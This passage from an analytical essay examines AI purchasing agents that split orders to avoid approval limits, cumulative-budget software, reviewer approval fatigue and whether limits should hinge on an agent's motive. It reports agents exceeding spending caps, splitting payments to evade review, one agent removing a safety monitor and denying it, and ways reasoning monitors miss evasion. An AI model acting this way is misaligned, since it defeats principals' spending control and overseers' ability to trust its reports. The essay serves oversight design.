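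The low overall rate is consistent with the compensation experiment, where the teams broke the cap in more than three-quarters of runs. In *Instrumental Choices*, an agent usually had to do something its instructions or the policy documents had ruled out. To break the cap in the compensation experiment, a service agent only had to make an ordinary payment without checking what the others had paid. Agents may be fairly reluctant to break a rule on purpose and still be very likely to exceed a cumulative limit.

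Some agents also handle budgets well. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), who work for the agent-payments company BlockRun, tested twelve models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three of the models passed 79 of the tasks without payment or budget errors. Nine of the twelve fell for a seller's trap at least once, most often a repeat charge or a price above the seller's list price. Those failures put the principal's money at risk without any evasion by the agent.

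### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gives one agent a task it could split to stay under a limit and then changes the limit to see whether the splitting stops. A brief search found no published test of this kind, although one may exist.

Two other papers test related behavior. *FinVault* (2026), a set of security tests for financial agents, includes an attacker who tries to make the agent split a large transfer to get around reporting thresholds (structuring). It does not test whether the agent would come up with the plan itself. *I-HITL* (2026) examines whether agents try to change their own spending caps when a cap conflicts with the user's request.

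Small changes to the refund test would fill the gap. Researchers could set the limit at $500 in half the trials and $1,500 in the other half, and count the payments. A full refund would have to be the right outcome, so that the agent had a reason to find a way to pay it.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Reading this reasoning looks like a much easier way to establish a motive than rerunning the agent under different limits. For example, an investigator could never have told from the amounts of Gemini's two credits alone that it was trying to satisfy an imagined evaluator.

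Agents are often open about breaking rules. Okamoto and colleagues collected more than 6,000 violations of the purchasing rule, and the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of them. The share of violations where it didn't ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models. The two models with the highest shares were among the four that followed the rule most often, so a model that rarely breaks rules isn't necessarily easy to investigate when it does.

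An agent that mentions the approval rule is aware of it, but the rule may not be the reason for its choice. If a purchasing agent writes that it is using five orders to avoid asking for approval, that is strong evidence of purposeful evasion. If it writes only that each order is within the limit, it could be evading the rule on purpose or splitting the purchase unintentionally.

An agent's silence is harder to interpret. In the compensation experiment, at least five agents searched the company's policies and then went over the cap without acknowledging it. They may have missed the relevant passage, or read it and not mentioned it. A principal who takes silence as a sign of innocence would clear them in either case.

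Someone also has to read the reasoning, and an agent can produce far more of it than a person can check. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tested automated readers on statements by agents that spend money. In one statement, an agent plans to split a payment into three to stay under the per-transaction limit. A language model judge scored it 0.95 on a scale where 1 is most suspicious. Garak, a security scanner that looks for attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions, scored it 0 because it contains no such attempt.

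The judge did much worse when the agent's reasoning didn't match its payment, scoring only 0.05 on these cases. It was given the reasoning but not the payment, so it could not detect the contradiction. If a purchasing agent writes that it is buying two monitors for one office and then places four more orders, a reader needs both the reasoning and the order records to see the problem. The judge also had a false alarm rate of 13.3%.

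Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts. It examines more generally how AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. A motive test for splitting relies heavily on investigation after an incident.

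In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Dividing $1,900 into orders below $500 is easy arithmetic that a capable model may not need to write down. Written reasoning that never mentions the limit is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the limit didn't influence the model's orders.

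Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their agents on what changed in the system, such as whether credits had moved between teams. They did this partly because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent measure is its total spending, which an auditor can calculate from the order records even if the agent wrote no reasoning.

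## How limits on cumulative effect work and what they cost

An auditor can add up an agent's order records and find that it spent $1,900, but by then the money is gone. A cumulative limit requires the same addition before each purchase. The agent can't be trusted to do it, because it may lose track of what it has spent or, if it is trying to avoid approval, leave something out. Designers therefore keep the total in separate software that every purchase has to pass through.

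### Keeping the total

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes such a system for companies that run many agents at once. When an agent proposes an action, software outside the agent calculates a charge, which for a spending limit can simply be the price. The software adds this charge to the money already spent and the money reserved for actions in progress. If the total is within the budget, the software reserves the charge and allows the action. Otherwise it refuses the action or refers it to a person. The software records the reserved money as spent when the action is complete, or releases it if the action falls through.

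In symbols, let *S* be the amount spent, *R* the amount reserved, *c* the charge for the proposed action and *B* the budget. The action can go ahead only if

*S* + *R* + *c* ≤ *B*.

Suppose the principal sets a budget of $500 for the whole monitor task. The agent's first order costs $380. Nothing has been spent or reserved, so the sum is $380 and the order goes through. For the second order, the sum is $380 already spent, $0 reserved and $380 for the new order. The total of $760 is over the budget, so the software refers the order to a manager.

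If the manager approves only the second order, the agent has to ask again for the third, fourth and fifth. The manager could instead approve the remaining $1,520 at once. In Mohammadi's design, an approval like this creates a separate allowance with its own record and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged, so the agent wouldn't have an extra $1,520 to spend on other things.

An agent that reports its own prices could make the total too low by entering $38 instead of $380. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for controlling agents' payments, has the signing software ignore the agent's description and read the amount and recipient from the payment it is about to sign. Wang states that this fails if the agent has another way to sign payments. For example, a purchasing agent could use a company card saved in its browser, and the order would not pass through the software.

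### Reserving money before spending it

A running total can fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose five subagents share a $500 limit and each submits a $380 order at the same moment. Every order passes the check because the software hasn't recorded any spending yet, and the total reaches $1,900. To prevent this, the software has to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step. The second subagent's request then fails because only $120 is left.

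*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this failure with three subagents that shared a model-usage budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. The software estimated that each subagent's call would cost 31 units, but each cost 23. When the software checked the budget before the calls and recorded the cost afterwards, all three calls went ahead and cost 69 units in total. This overrun happened in all 30 runs. When the software reserved part of the budget before each call, the overrun happened in none of 30 runs. Khan had set the model to give nearly the same output every time, so the runs show how the failure works but not how common it is. The failure also occurs outside the laboratory. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their model-usage budgets, and 11 entries in a wider catalogue of 110 cases involve this kind of race between subagents.

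Reservations can also block work that the budget could have covered. With a budget of 60 units, only one of Khan's subagents could start because each needed to reserve 31, even though two calls would have cost only 46 in total. Khan's standard estimation method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Overestimating matters less for monitors, which have a fixed price, than for a service such as cloud computing, where the bill depends on use.

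Khan also tried dividing the budget into equal shares. This stopped subagents from spending each other's shares, but each share was only 20 units, too little for a single call, so none of the three subagents could start. With a budget of 100 units, each share was 33 and all three finished. Splitting the monitor budget into five shares of $100 would cause the same problem, because no share would cover a $190 monitor.

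Dividing a budget is still safer than copying it. If a root agent with a $500 limit creates five subagents and each gets its own $500 limit, the group can spend at least $2,500. In Wang's design, a subagent's limits come out of what its parent has left, and the software also deducts the subagent's purchases from the parent's budget, so the group can't spend more than the root agent could have alone. Requests for more money go to a person, and the parent agent can't approve them, which matters if the root agent is the one avoiding the limit.

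### Missing totals and early checks

A company can have a rule about totals and still not enforce it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens, which is useful because each needs a different repair. The paper relies on examples and tests nothing, and three of its four authors work for a vendor, runctrl.ai.

In one example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is under $100, but they total $270, and no part of the system adds them up. The fix is to check the daily total. Ma and colleagues applied the same fix to the customer service system whose agents kept exceeding the $40 cap.

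In the other example, the check exists but runs too early. An insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document lists $210,000, so the check passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000, but the insurer automatically quotes a price without repeating the check. Running the check again on the final total would fix this. A purchasing system could have the same fault if it checked a $380 order against a $500 limit before the supplier added $150 for delivery.

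Kurady and colleagues say that running the check last solves this when there is only one total. But a workflow with several totals that become final at different steps may have no single last point where all of them can be checked. They also recommend calculating totals from the original records instead of an agent's summary, because a summary may omit an order. If the system deletes the original records, nobody can reconstruct the total.

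### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi simulated what happens when many buyers respond to the same news. The simulation had 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 over a trading day. On a normal day the agents bought at different times and stayed within that amount. Then a supplier's price alert briefly made every agent a hundred times more likely to buy at any given moment.

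Mohammadi ran this 300 times. With only the limit on each order and a limit on how often each agent could buy, the company exceeded its tolerance in every run, and its exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With a shared budget, it never exceeded the tolerance. Without one, exposure grew with the number of agents, from within the tolerance for ten agents to 48 times the tolerance for a thousand.

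The simulated agents were simple random processes, not language models, so none of them was evading anything. The result is arithmetic about what per-action limits permit, and it doesn't show whether real agents would all act at once. Mohammadi offers some evidence that they can, from records of a public security test in which researchers had planted one malicious instruction where agents working on different tasks would find it. On average, 84% of the agents that found the same instruction took the same kind of external action.

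In the simulation, an attacker also deliberately split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the limit for a single order. Per-action limits let the whole sum through. Under the shared budget, the attacker still moved $459,000. Making the pieces smaller didn't change that figure, because the charge against the budget depended on the amount of money, not the number of payments. When Mohammadi also limited each agent to 5% of the shared budget, the figure fell to $200,000.

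Mohammadi's budget counts expected losses instead of prices, which makes it more flexible but easier to get wrong. The company stands to lose less on an order it can cancel for a refund than on a final one. In the simulation, the company recovered 75% of an order's value on average, but the software charged 52% of the value to the budget to allow for bad cases. In a test that mixed refundable and final orders, this approach let the agents do 1.8 times as much business as a limit on total prices did, at the same level of safety.

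The estimates can be wrong without anyone noticing. The company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs when the software charged half of what it should have, and in 77% when attackers passed off final transfers as refundable. It did so in 59% of runs when the price alert that caused the rush also made orders harder to recover, even though the recorded total was still within the budget. A limit on dollars spent avoids these errors because prices don't have to be estimated, and it is enough for the monitors.

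Stopping the agents only after losses appear works less well. Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker that halted all purchases once losses reached the tolerance. When the delay was as long as the rush, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance before purchases stopped.

### Which purchases to add together

The inequality is easy to apply once a company has decided what goes into the total, but most errors come from that decision. The company has to choose a period, decide whose purchases count, and work out which purchases belong together.

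A limit over a short period misses a slow build-up. With a limit of $500 a day, an agent can spend $450 every day and reach $13,500 in a 30-day month. A monthly limit of $5,000 would stop it on the twelfth day. But a long period also groups unrelated purchases together. If an office has spent $4,800 by the 26th on paper, chairs and repairs, the monthly limit blocks a $250 replacement for a broken router. The same difficulty arises in law, where periods range from one day for cash deposits to a year for VAT.

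If a $500 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $500 at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 ten minutes later. A rolling limit, which always covers the previous 24 hours, prevents this. Wang's design has rolling limits for 24 hours and seven days, and a separate limit for the calendar month. Wang acknowledges that an agent could still spend the whole day's budget within seconds after purchasing opens. In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker who spread payments over three budget periods got 72% of the money through, because the budget renewed each time.

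Some budgets refill gradually, such as the risk budget that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* for agents' access to computer systems. The idea of a risk budget predates AI agents. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community suggested giving employees tokens to spend on access to secret documents. Designers of later systems worried that people would use up whatever remained just before their budgets expired. Gradual refilling removes that deadline, but it permits more spending than the stated limit suggests. If a spending budget holds up to $500 and refills at $500 a day, an agent can spend $500 immediately and another $500 over the next 24 hours.

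Deciding whose purchases count involves a similar trade-off. Keeping a separate total for each agent doesn't stop the five subagents that each spend $380. A single total for the whole company does, but one careless team can then use up everyone's budget. Mohammadi tested this with a workflow that bought far too much. Under one shared total, another workflow that was working normally could complete only 48% of its work. Giving workflows their own budgets within the company's total raised this to 89%. The software therefore has to check each purchase against the totals for the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuse any purchase that would exceed one of those limits.

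Those totals depend on knowing who is buying. If one agent uses three accounts under different names, the system may keep three totals, and Kurady and colleagues point out that better records don't help if they are grouped under the wrong owner. Using several currencies can also split the total. Wang's software keeps a separate limit for each currency or token and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with limits in two currencies can spend the full limit in each.

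The hardest part of applying a cumulative limit is deciding which purchases to add together. A company could add up everything it buys from one supplier in a day. Unrelated $300 orders for toner and a chair would then break a $500 limit, while ten monitors bought from five suppliers would pass. Grouping purchases by task would catch the monitors, but only if the agent can't define the tasks. An agent that could start a new task for each office would get a new $500 budget each time. The Army's known-requirement test suggests grouping purchases by the principal's original request, which was for ten monitors. This works when there is a single clear request, but less well when the agent has a standing instruction to keep the offices supplied.

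Money isn't always the right thing to count either. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payment and allows the agent to switch at most one. Suppose the payment of 12 should go to its alternative recipient and an attacker has taken over the agent. A limit on the total sent to alternative recipients has to be at least 12 for the correct payment to go through, which also leaves room for all three payments of 4. The attacker can send the 12 to its original recipient and the three payments of 4 to their alternatives, so that all 24 units go to the wrong people. If the limit instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect at most 16. The advantage was smaller in the paper's tests on adapted datasets, which used more realistic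 payments. Counting payments there reduced the worst possible loss by about 3% to 17%.

### What AP2 specifies

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines several constraints a user can put in an open mandate. An amount range limits each payment, and a budget limits the total. A recurrence constraint sets how often the agent may reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times. The company that supplies the payment credentials must check these constraints with deterministic code, not a language model. To do so, it must track earlier payments under the same mandate.

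AP2 also restricts splitting directly. A user can sign a mandate that lists the items to buy, and a checkout satisfies it only if the quantities match exactly. According to the specification, this check doesn't support spreading one mandate over several checkouts, partly because of the risk of duplicate orders. A mandate for ten monitors therefore requires a single checkout for all ten, and agent A couldn't split it into five orders, even for a good reason.

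The agent prepares the mandates for the user to sign, so it could still ask for five mandates of two monitors each. Each would have its own budget, and the user would have to notice that they belonged together. The specification also does not cover how one agent delegates a mandate to another, where a parent agent's budget would have to limit its subagents. These gaps may close as the work continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards.

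### Purchases that should have gone through

Agent A's five orders are exactly what the principal wanted, but if the manager takes three days to reply, four offices wait three days for their monitors. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how often it happens, and Mohammadi's simulation gives some idea of how the frequency varies with the size of the budget.

A budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those during the rush. Some of the blocked purchases may well have been good, since each agent was responding sensibly to a rising price. The rush also used up the budget, so agents could make few routine purchases afterwards until it renewed. Doubling the budget let more purchases through, but the company then exceeded its tolerance in up to a third of runs.

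Letting a person approve exceptions worked better than a larger budget. When an approver could approve up to 50 actions per period, 93% of the purchases after the rush went ahead, and the company took on an extra $75,000 of risk, with its acceptance on record. The simulation assumed that the approver was available and made sensible decisions, but real approvers often don't read what they approve.

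### Reviewers who approve by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

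Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with that check. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and people guarding their own money may do better. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain by low stakes alone.

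Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans. That is a reason to ask a manager once about $1,900 of monitors instead of four times about individual $380 orders. A cumulative limit that produces a request for every order after the first would train the manager to click "approve". An attacker could also cause this on purpose. Wang gives the example of 50 requests in 30 minutes and concedes that AESP has no defence against it yet.

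The content of the request also matters, because a manager who sees "two monitors, $380" has no reason to refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether people decide better when a request shows its combined effect. They designed a screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal. The screen shows the user's instruction, a statement that the file contains raw invoice rows, and links to the recorded steps behind that statement.

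The study had 80 participants, 20 for each of four versions of the screen. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of each person's decisions were about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
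| The action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts in the Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The main comparison is between the last two rows, because those reviewers had the same facts arranged differently. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Giving reviewers the full log instead of a short description produced a larger drop in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 32.5%, although reviewers took more than twice as long.

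The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A manager who meets one bad request in a thousand is more likely to approve by habit, so results in practice could be considerably worse. The new screen also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these whether they used the log or the ledger.

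Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind that screen as an automatic block, using two small language models as the agents. Out of 120 runs per agent that contained an attack, the block reduced the number with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the block, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

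The block depended heavily on its record of earlier steps. The software recognised 86% of the violations that could be detected only from those steps, but 20% when Hossain and colleagues removed the record. Gaps in the record also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed to 77%, because the software blocked any action it couldn't assess. A company that can't see all of its agents' purchases would similarly have to choose between blocking orders it can't add up and letting them through.

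## Should a limit depend on the agent's motive?

A cumulative limit delays agent A's orders as much as agent B's, although agent A split its purchase only because it had five offices to supply. A principal might prefer a limit that stops agent B and leaves agent A alone. The argument for ignoring motive and counting the total has four premises:

1. An approval limit exists to cap what the principal can lose and to make sure that someone reviews large commitments.
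2. Orders that reach $1,900 without approval defeat both aims, whatever the agent's reason for splitting them.
3. An agent that reaches the limit only has to ask. The limit doesn't punish the agent, so it can apply to one that has done nothing wrong.
4. Finding out an agent's motive before a purchase is expensive and often inconclusive, while adding up prices is easy.

If all four claims are true, the limit should depend on the total. Each is open to challenge, and some challenges partly succeed.

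### Why an evader's purchases may be worse

Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's account of US law on acting for others, which defines an agent as someone who acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". By that standard, agents A and B did the same thing, because each spent $1,900 when the principal had kept control of anything above $500.

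Even if the two agents spend the same total without approval, they can cost the principal different amounts, because they may avoid review of different purchases. In an invented example, each agent makes 50 purchases of $1,900 in a year, and a manager who saw them all would refuse five. Agent A splits the ten that have several delivery addresses. If those are no worse than the rest, the manager would have refused one of them on average. Agent B splits ten that it expects the manager to refuse. If it predicts well, those ten include all five bad purchases. Both agents spend $19,000 without approval, but the unwanted purchases come to an average of $1,900 for agent A and $9,500 for agent B.

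A missed review therefore matters more when the agent expected a refusal. Splitting orders only because the manager takes three days to reply is less serious, since the purchases the agent hides are probably no worse than agent A's.

An agent that evades one limit may also evade the next. In October 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). An agent willing to do that might also evade a cumulative limit, for example by paying with a card saved in the browser. But evading one limit is uncertain evidence that an agent will evade another. Most of the business owners in the IRS forfeiture cases had avoided bank reports but, as far as auditors could tell, had nothing worse to hide.

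These differences are good reasons to watch agent B more closely or give it a lower limit. They are weaker reasons to exempt agent A. Despite its innocent motive, it can also order two monitors for an office that closes in March, a mistake the manager would have caught.

### Who pays for the delay

Asking for approval can delay work that nobody objects to, though it isn't a punishment. An innocent shopkeeper caught by the law against structuring suffers under a rule that someone else wrote. An approval limit mostly burdens the principal, who set it and can raise it. Delays to agent A's orders are therefore mainly a problem of efficiency rather than fairness.

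There are exceptions. A customer with three genuine complaints may get nothing for the last one because the company caps compensation at $40, even though the customer had no say in the cap. A limit can also become a punishment if the consequences of exceeding it become more severe. A company that disciplines the employee who set up an agent whenever the agent's total passes $500 should first find out whether the employee did anything wrong.

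The efficiency problem can be put in figures. Let *p* be the chance that the manager would refuse a purchase, *L* the amount a refusal would save, and *d* the cost of asking, including any delay. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *d*.

In the example above, the manager would refuse one in ten of agent A's split purchases, so asking about one saves $190 on average. The manager would refuse half of agent B's, so asking about one saves $950 on average. If each request costs $300 because offices have to wait for their monitors, the principal should want agent B to ask and agent A to buy without asking.

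A principal who can't tell the agents apart has to treat all splits alike. If half of them are purposeful evasion, asking saves an average of $570 per purchase and costs $300. If fewer than about one in seven are, asking about all of them costs more than it saves. The objection about innocent work is therefore serious where evasion is rare and approval is slow. A motive test is one remedy, but the principal could also raise the limit or arrange faster approval. If the manager replied within the hour and the cost of asking fell to $100, it would be worth asking even about agent A's purchases.

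### Testing for motive in advance

A company can learn something about an agent's motives before giving it any money by running the waived-limit test, which compares how often the agent splits orders with and without a limit. The company can then exempt agents that behave like agent A. This undermines the claim that nobody can establish motive in time.

These test results soon go out of date, however. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, shows that OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9 and plans to retire it there, with some exceptions, on December 23. A company that tested its purchasing agent on that model in July would have to repeat the tests within six months. Even an up-to-date result wouldn't show why the agent split a particular order.

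Chiappetta and Mahari would instead adjust oversight to how purposefully a system behaves in general. They convert their average score into a level from 0 to 4. In their example, a system that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, so a lawyer must approve its key clauses. A company could calculate this score before the system buys anything. But an agent that plans well and tracks its spending would probably score higher than one that loses count, and so face more supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest restraining a system by reducing how long it remembers things. That might weaken a long-running plan to evade a limit, but it would also make an innocent agent more likely to forget what it had already spent.

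Evidence about a single purchase can be useful even when it is unreliable. Suppose that only one split in twenty is purposeful, so asking about every split at $300 each isn't worthwhile. Suppose also that an automated reader checks the agents' written reasoning. It flags 90% of the purposeful splits and mistakenly flags 13.3% of the others, the false alarm rate of the language model judge in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. Out of 1,000 splits, it flags 45 of the 50 purposeful ones and about 126 of the other 950. About a quarter of the flagged purchases are evasion, but asking about one saves about $390 on average, so the principal gains by asking.

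In this example, the principal does better by considering motive than by asking about every split or none. But 829 split purchases, worth nearly $1.6 million, still go ahead without review, and the automated reader would let the same agents spend twice as much if their reasoning looked innocent. Evidence of motive can help a principal decide which purchases are most worth a manager's time, but it can't cap the loss, because an agent that isn't trying to evade the limit can still spend all the money it has access to.

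### Which orders belong together

A more basic objection is that an effects test can't avoid purpose. Before software can total the orders, someone has to decide which ones to count together. Ten monitors bought from five suppliers belong in one total because they all serve the same goal, while toner from one of those suppliers is left out because it serves a different goal. If the total depends on the agent's goal, the effects test seems to require the judgment about purpose that it was meant to avoid.

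"Purpose" can mean the purpose of the task, which is to equip five offices with monitors, or the agent's aim of avoiding approval. Agents A and B have the same task and differ only in whether they want to avoid approval, so a rule that groups orders by task treats them alike. The purpose of the task is also much easier to prove than an aim of avoiding approval, because the principal usually wrote it down when asking for the monitors.

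This works well for a single clear request, but a goal can be part of a larger one. An agent might buy monitors to equip the Leeds office as part of opening five offices. If the task is equipping Leeds, the agent spends $380 on monitors. If the task is opening all five offices, the total also includes the desks, routers and phones, and a $500 limit would require approval for almost everything. Both descriptions are true of the same agent, so studying its goals more closely won't settle which one to use. The principal has to choose, preferably before the agent starts buying.

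Kolt's example of a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million is harder still. Every purchase over several months serves that one request, so grouping by request puts them all in one total. The user would need smaller groups, such as one for each product line, but the agent may be the only one who knows what the product lines are, in which case the user has to rely on the agent's own plan.

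The two kinds of purpose are hard to separate when an agent has two reasonable ways to divide its work and chooses the one that keeps each task below $500. The total for each task is correct, but the agent has chosen the tasks to evade the limit. EU procurement law deals with a similar difficulty by using both tests. It applies an effects test to dividing a contract, with an exception for objective reasons, and a motive test to choosing the method for estimating the contract's value.

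A principal can avoid judging an agent's goals by adding up everything the agent spends in a month, much as banks add up a customer's cash transactions for the day. This total combines unrelated purchases, such as toner and monitors, so the agent has to ask for approval more often. An effects test can therefore work without considering purpose, but a precise one has to consider the purpose of the task. An effects test may also need to be paired with a motive test for agents that define their own tasks.

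### Other rules a principal could use

A principal can consider both motive and the total. The table compares five possible rules in four situations. It assumes a $500 limit and, for every rule that uses a total, a shared record of what all the agents have spent.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Five subagents that can't see each other's orders | $200 invoice with new bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
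| Total only | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval | Goes through |
| Motive only | Goes through | Needs approval if someone detects the motive | Goes through | Goes through |
| Total, with an excuse for objective reasons | Goes through if separate addresses count | Same as agent A | Same as agent A | Goes through |
| Total decides review, motive decides the response | Needs approval | Needs approval, then an investigation | Needs approval | Goes through |
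| What the principal would want to be asked about | Should ask | Should ask | None may know enough to ask | Should ask |

A rule that considers only motive never delays an innocent agent. An evader also can't escape it by waiting for a new month, because the rule doesn't depend on a period. The US rule on carrying cash across the border uses a motive test for this reason. But a motive test used alone misses every total that builds up by accident. In the customer service experiment, teams of agents exceeded a $40 cap in most runs without clear evidence that any agent meant to. Using only a motive test also gives developers little reason to build agents that track their spending, since an agent that never knows the total can't be trying to hide it.

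One compromise is to excuse splits that have an objective reason, as EU procurement does. The principal could publish a list of acceptable reasons, such as a supplier's maximum order size, and software could check some of them. The list would have to be fixed in advance, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any split. However, agent B also has five offices to supply, so it could use the same excuse as agent A. Separate addresses are also a good reason to place five orders but not to skip approval, since the agent could ask once for all five. A better excuse would show that a review is unnecessary, for example because the principal has already approved $1,900 for monitors.

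A principal can also use the total to determine when the agent must ask for approval, and use motive to decide what happens afterwards. The agent has to stop at $500, and a manager approves or refuses the purchase on its merits. If the records then suggest that the agent was trying to avoid approval, someone investigates without delaying the monitors. Depending on the result, the principal might lower the agent's limit, change its instructions or stop using the model, because the agent's motive is evidence of how far it can be trusted in future.

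The response should also depend on what went wrong. An agent that lost count needs access to a ledger, while one that was avoiding review may need a lower limit or closer supervision. This rule's weakness is that someone has to investigate. A busy manager may approve the monitors without asking why the agent split the order, or may assume from the pattern alone that it was evading review, as the IRS often did. A principal could reasonably lower a limit on modest evidence, because that change is easy to reverse, but should have better evidence before discarding a useful agent or accusing the employee who configured it.

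The *Restatement* suggests a rule that depends on what the principal wants. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal has designated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Both kinds of authority depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when deciding how to act. The law is about people, but a principal could hold a program to the same standard.

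A reasonable buyer who must ask before placing an order above $500 would normally realise that the manager is worried about spending, and that five orders of $380 raise the same worry. Agents A and B should therefore both ask. If the manager had set the limit only because the supplier's website rejects large card payments, both could split the order freely. Under this rule, an agent's motive matters mainly as evidence of what the manager would want. If agent B splits an order because it expects a refusal, it has good reason to think the manager would want to be asked.

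This rule can also cover risks unrelated to payment size. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Changed bank details can be a sign of fraud, so the principal is likely to refuse even a $200 invoice. A spending limit would not detect the change, and the agent's motive is irrelevant.

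The difficulty is that the agent has to judge what its principal would want. It might reason that the manager would have approved the monitors anyway and place the orders without asking. In a Model Spec passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a similar mistake, saying that the model should not treat its prediction of what a user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". KIberblick reports that, under the Spec, preferences inferred from context may also never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. An agent that has noticed its manager dislikes interruptions would still have to ask about an order above $500.

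### What developers tell their models

Software can enforce a limit on the total whether or not the agent cooperates, but the agent has to be instructed to follow a rule about what the principal would want. Principals can write such instructions, and model developers have their own.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it has a new note that the model should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action, and a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. A root agent that hands five purchases to five subagents to avoid approval would circumvent a restriction through delegation. Splitting one order into five is arguably indirect action, although the wording doesn't mention splitting.

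In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. It had not yet used the draft in training. "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that requirement, the agent whose offices open on Friday and whose manager takes three days to reply would have to miss the deadline.

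Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

An instruction not to work around limits is aimed at agents like agent B. To follow it, a model has to recognise that its plan works around a limit. Agent A plans to send two monitors to each office, and that plan has no evasive step to remove. The instruction also does little to stop an agent that splits orders out of a habit it learned in training, or subagents that can't see each other's purchases. All of these agents could follow the instruction as they understand it and still spend $1,900 without approval.

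Other parts of the Model Spec could apply to agent A. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and agent A can foresee that nobody will review the total. The Spec also has a principle about controlling and communicating side effects, which Mowshowitz notes OpenAI has moved from the root level, reserved for the Spec's own rules, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Unless a user overrides it, the model has some reason to mention the $1,900. But it still has to notice that the total matters, and an agent placing a $380 order under a $500 limit may not think about the total.

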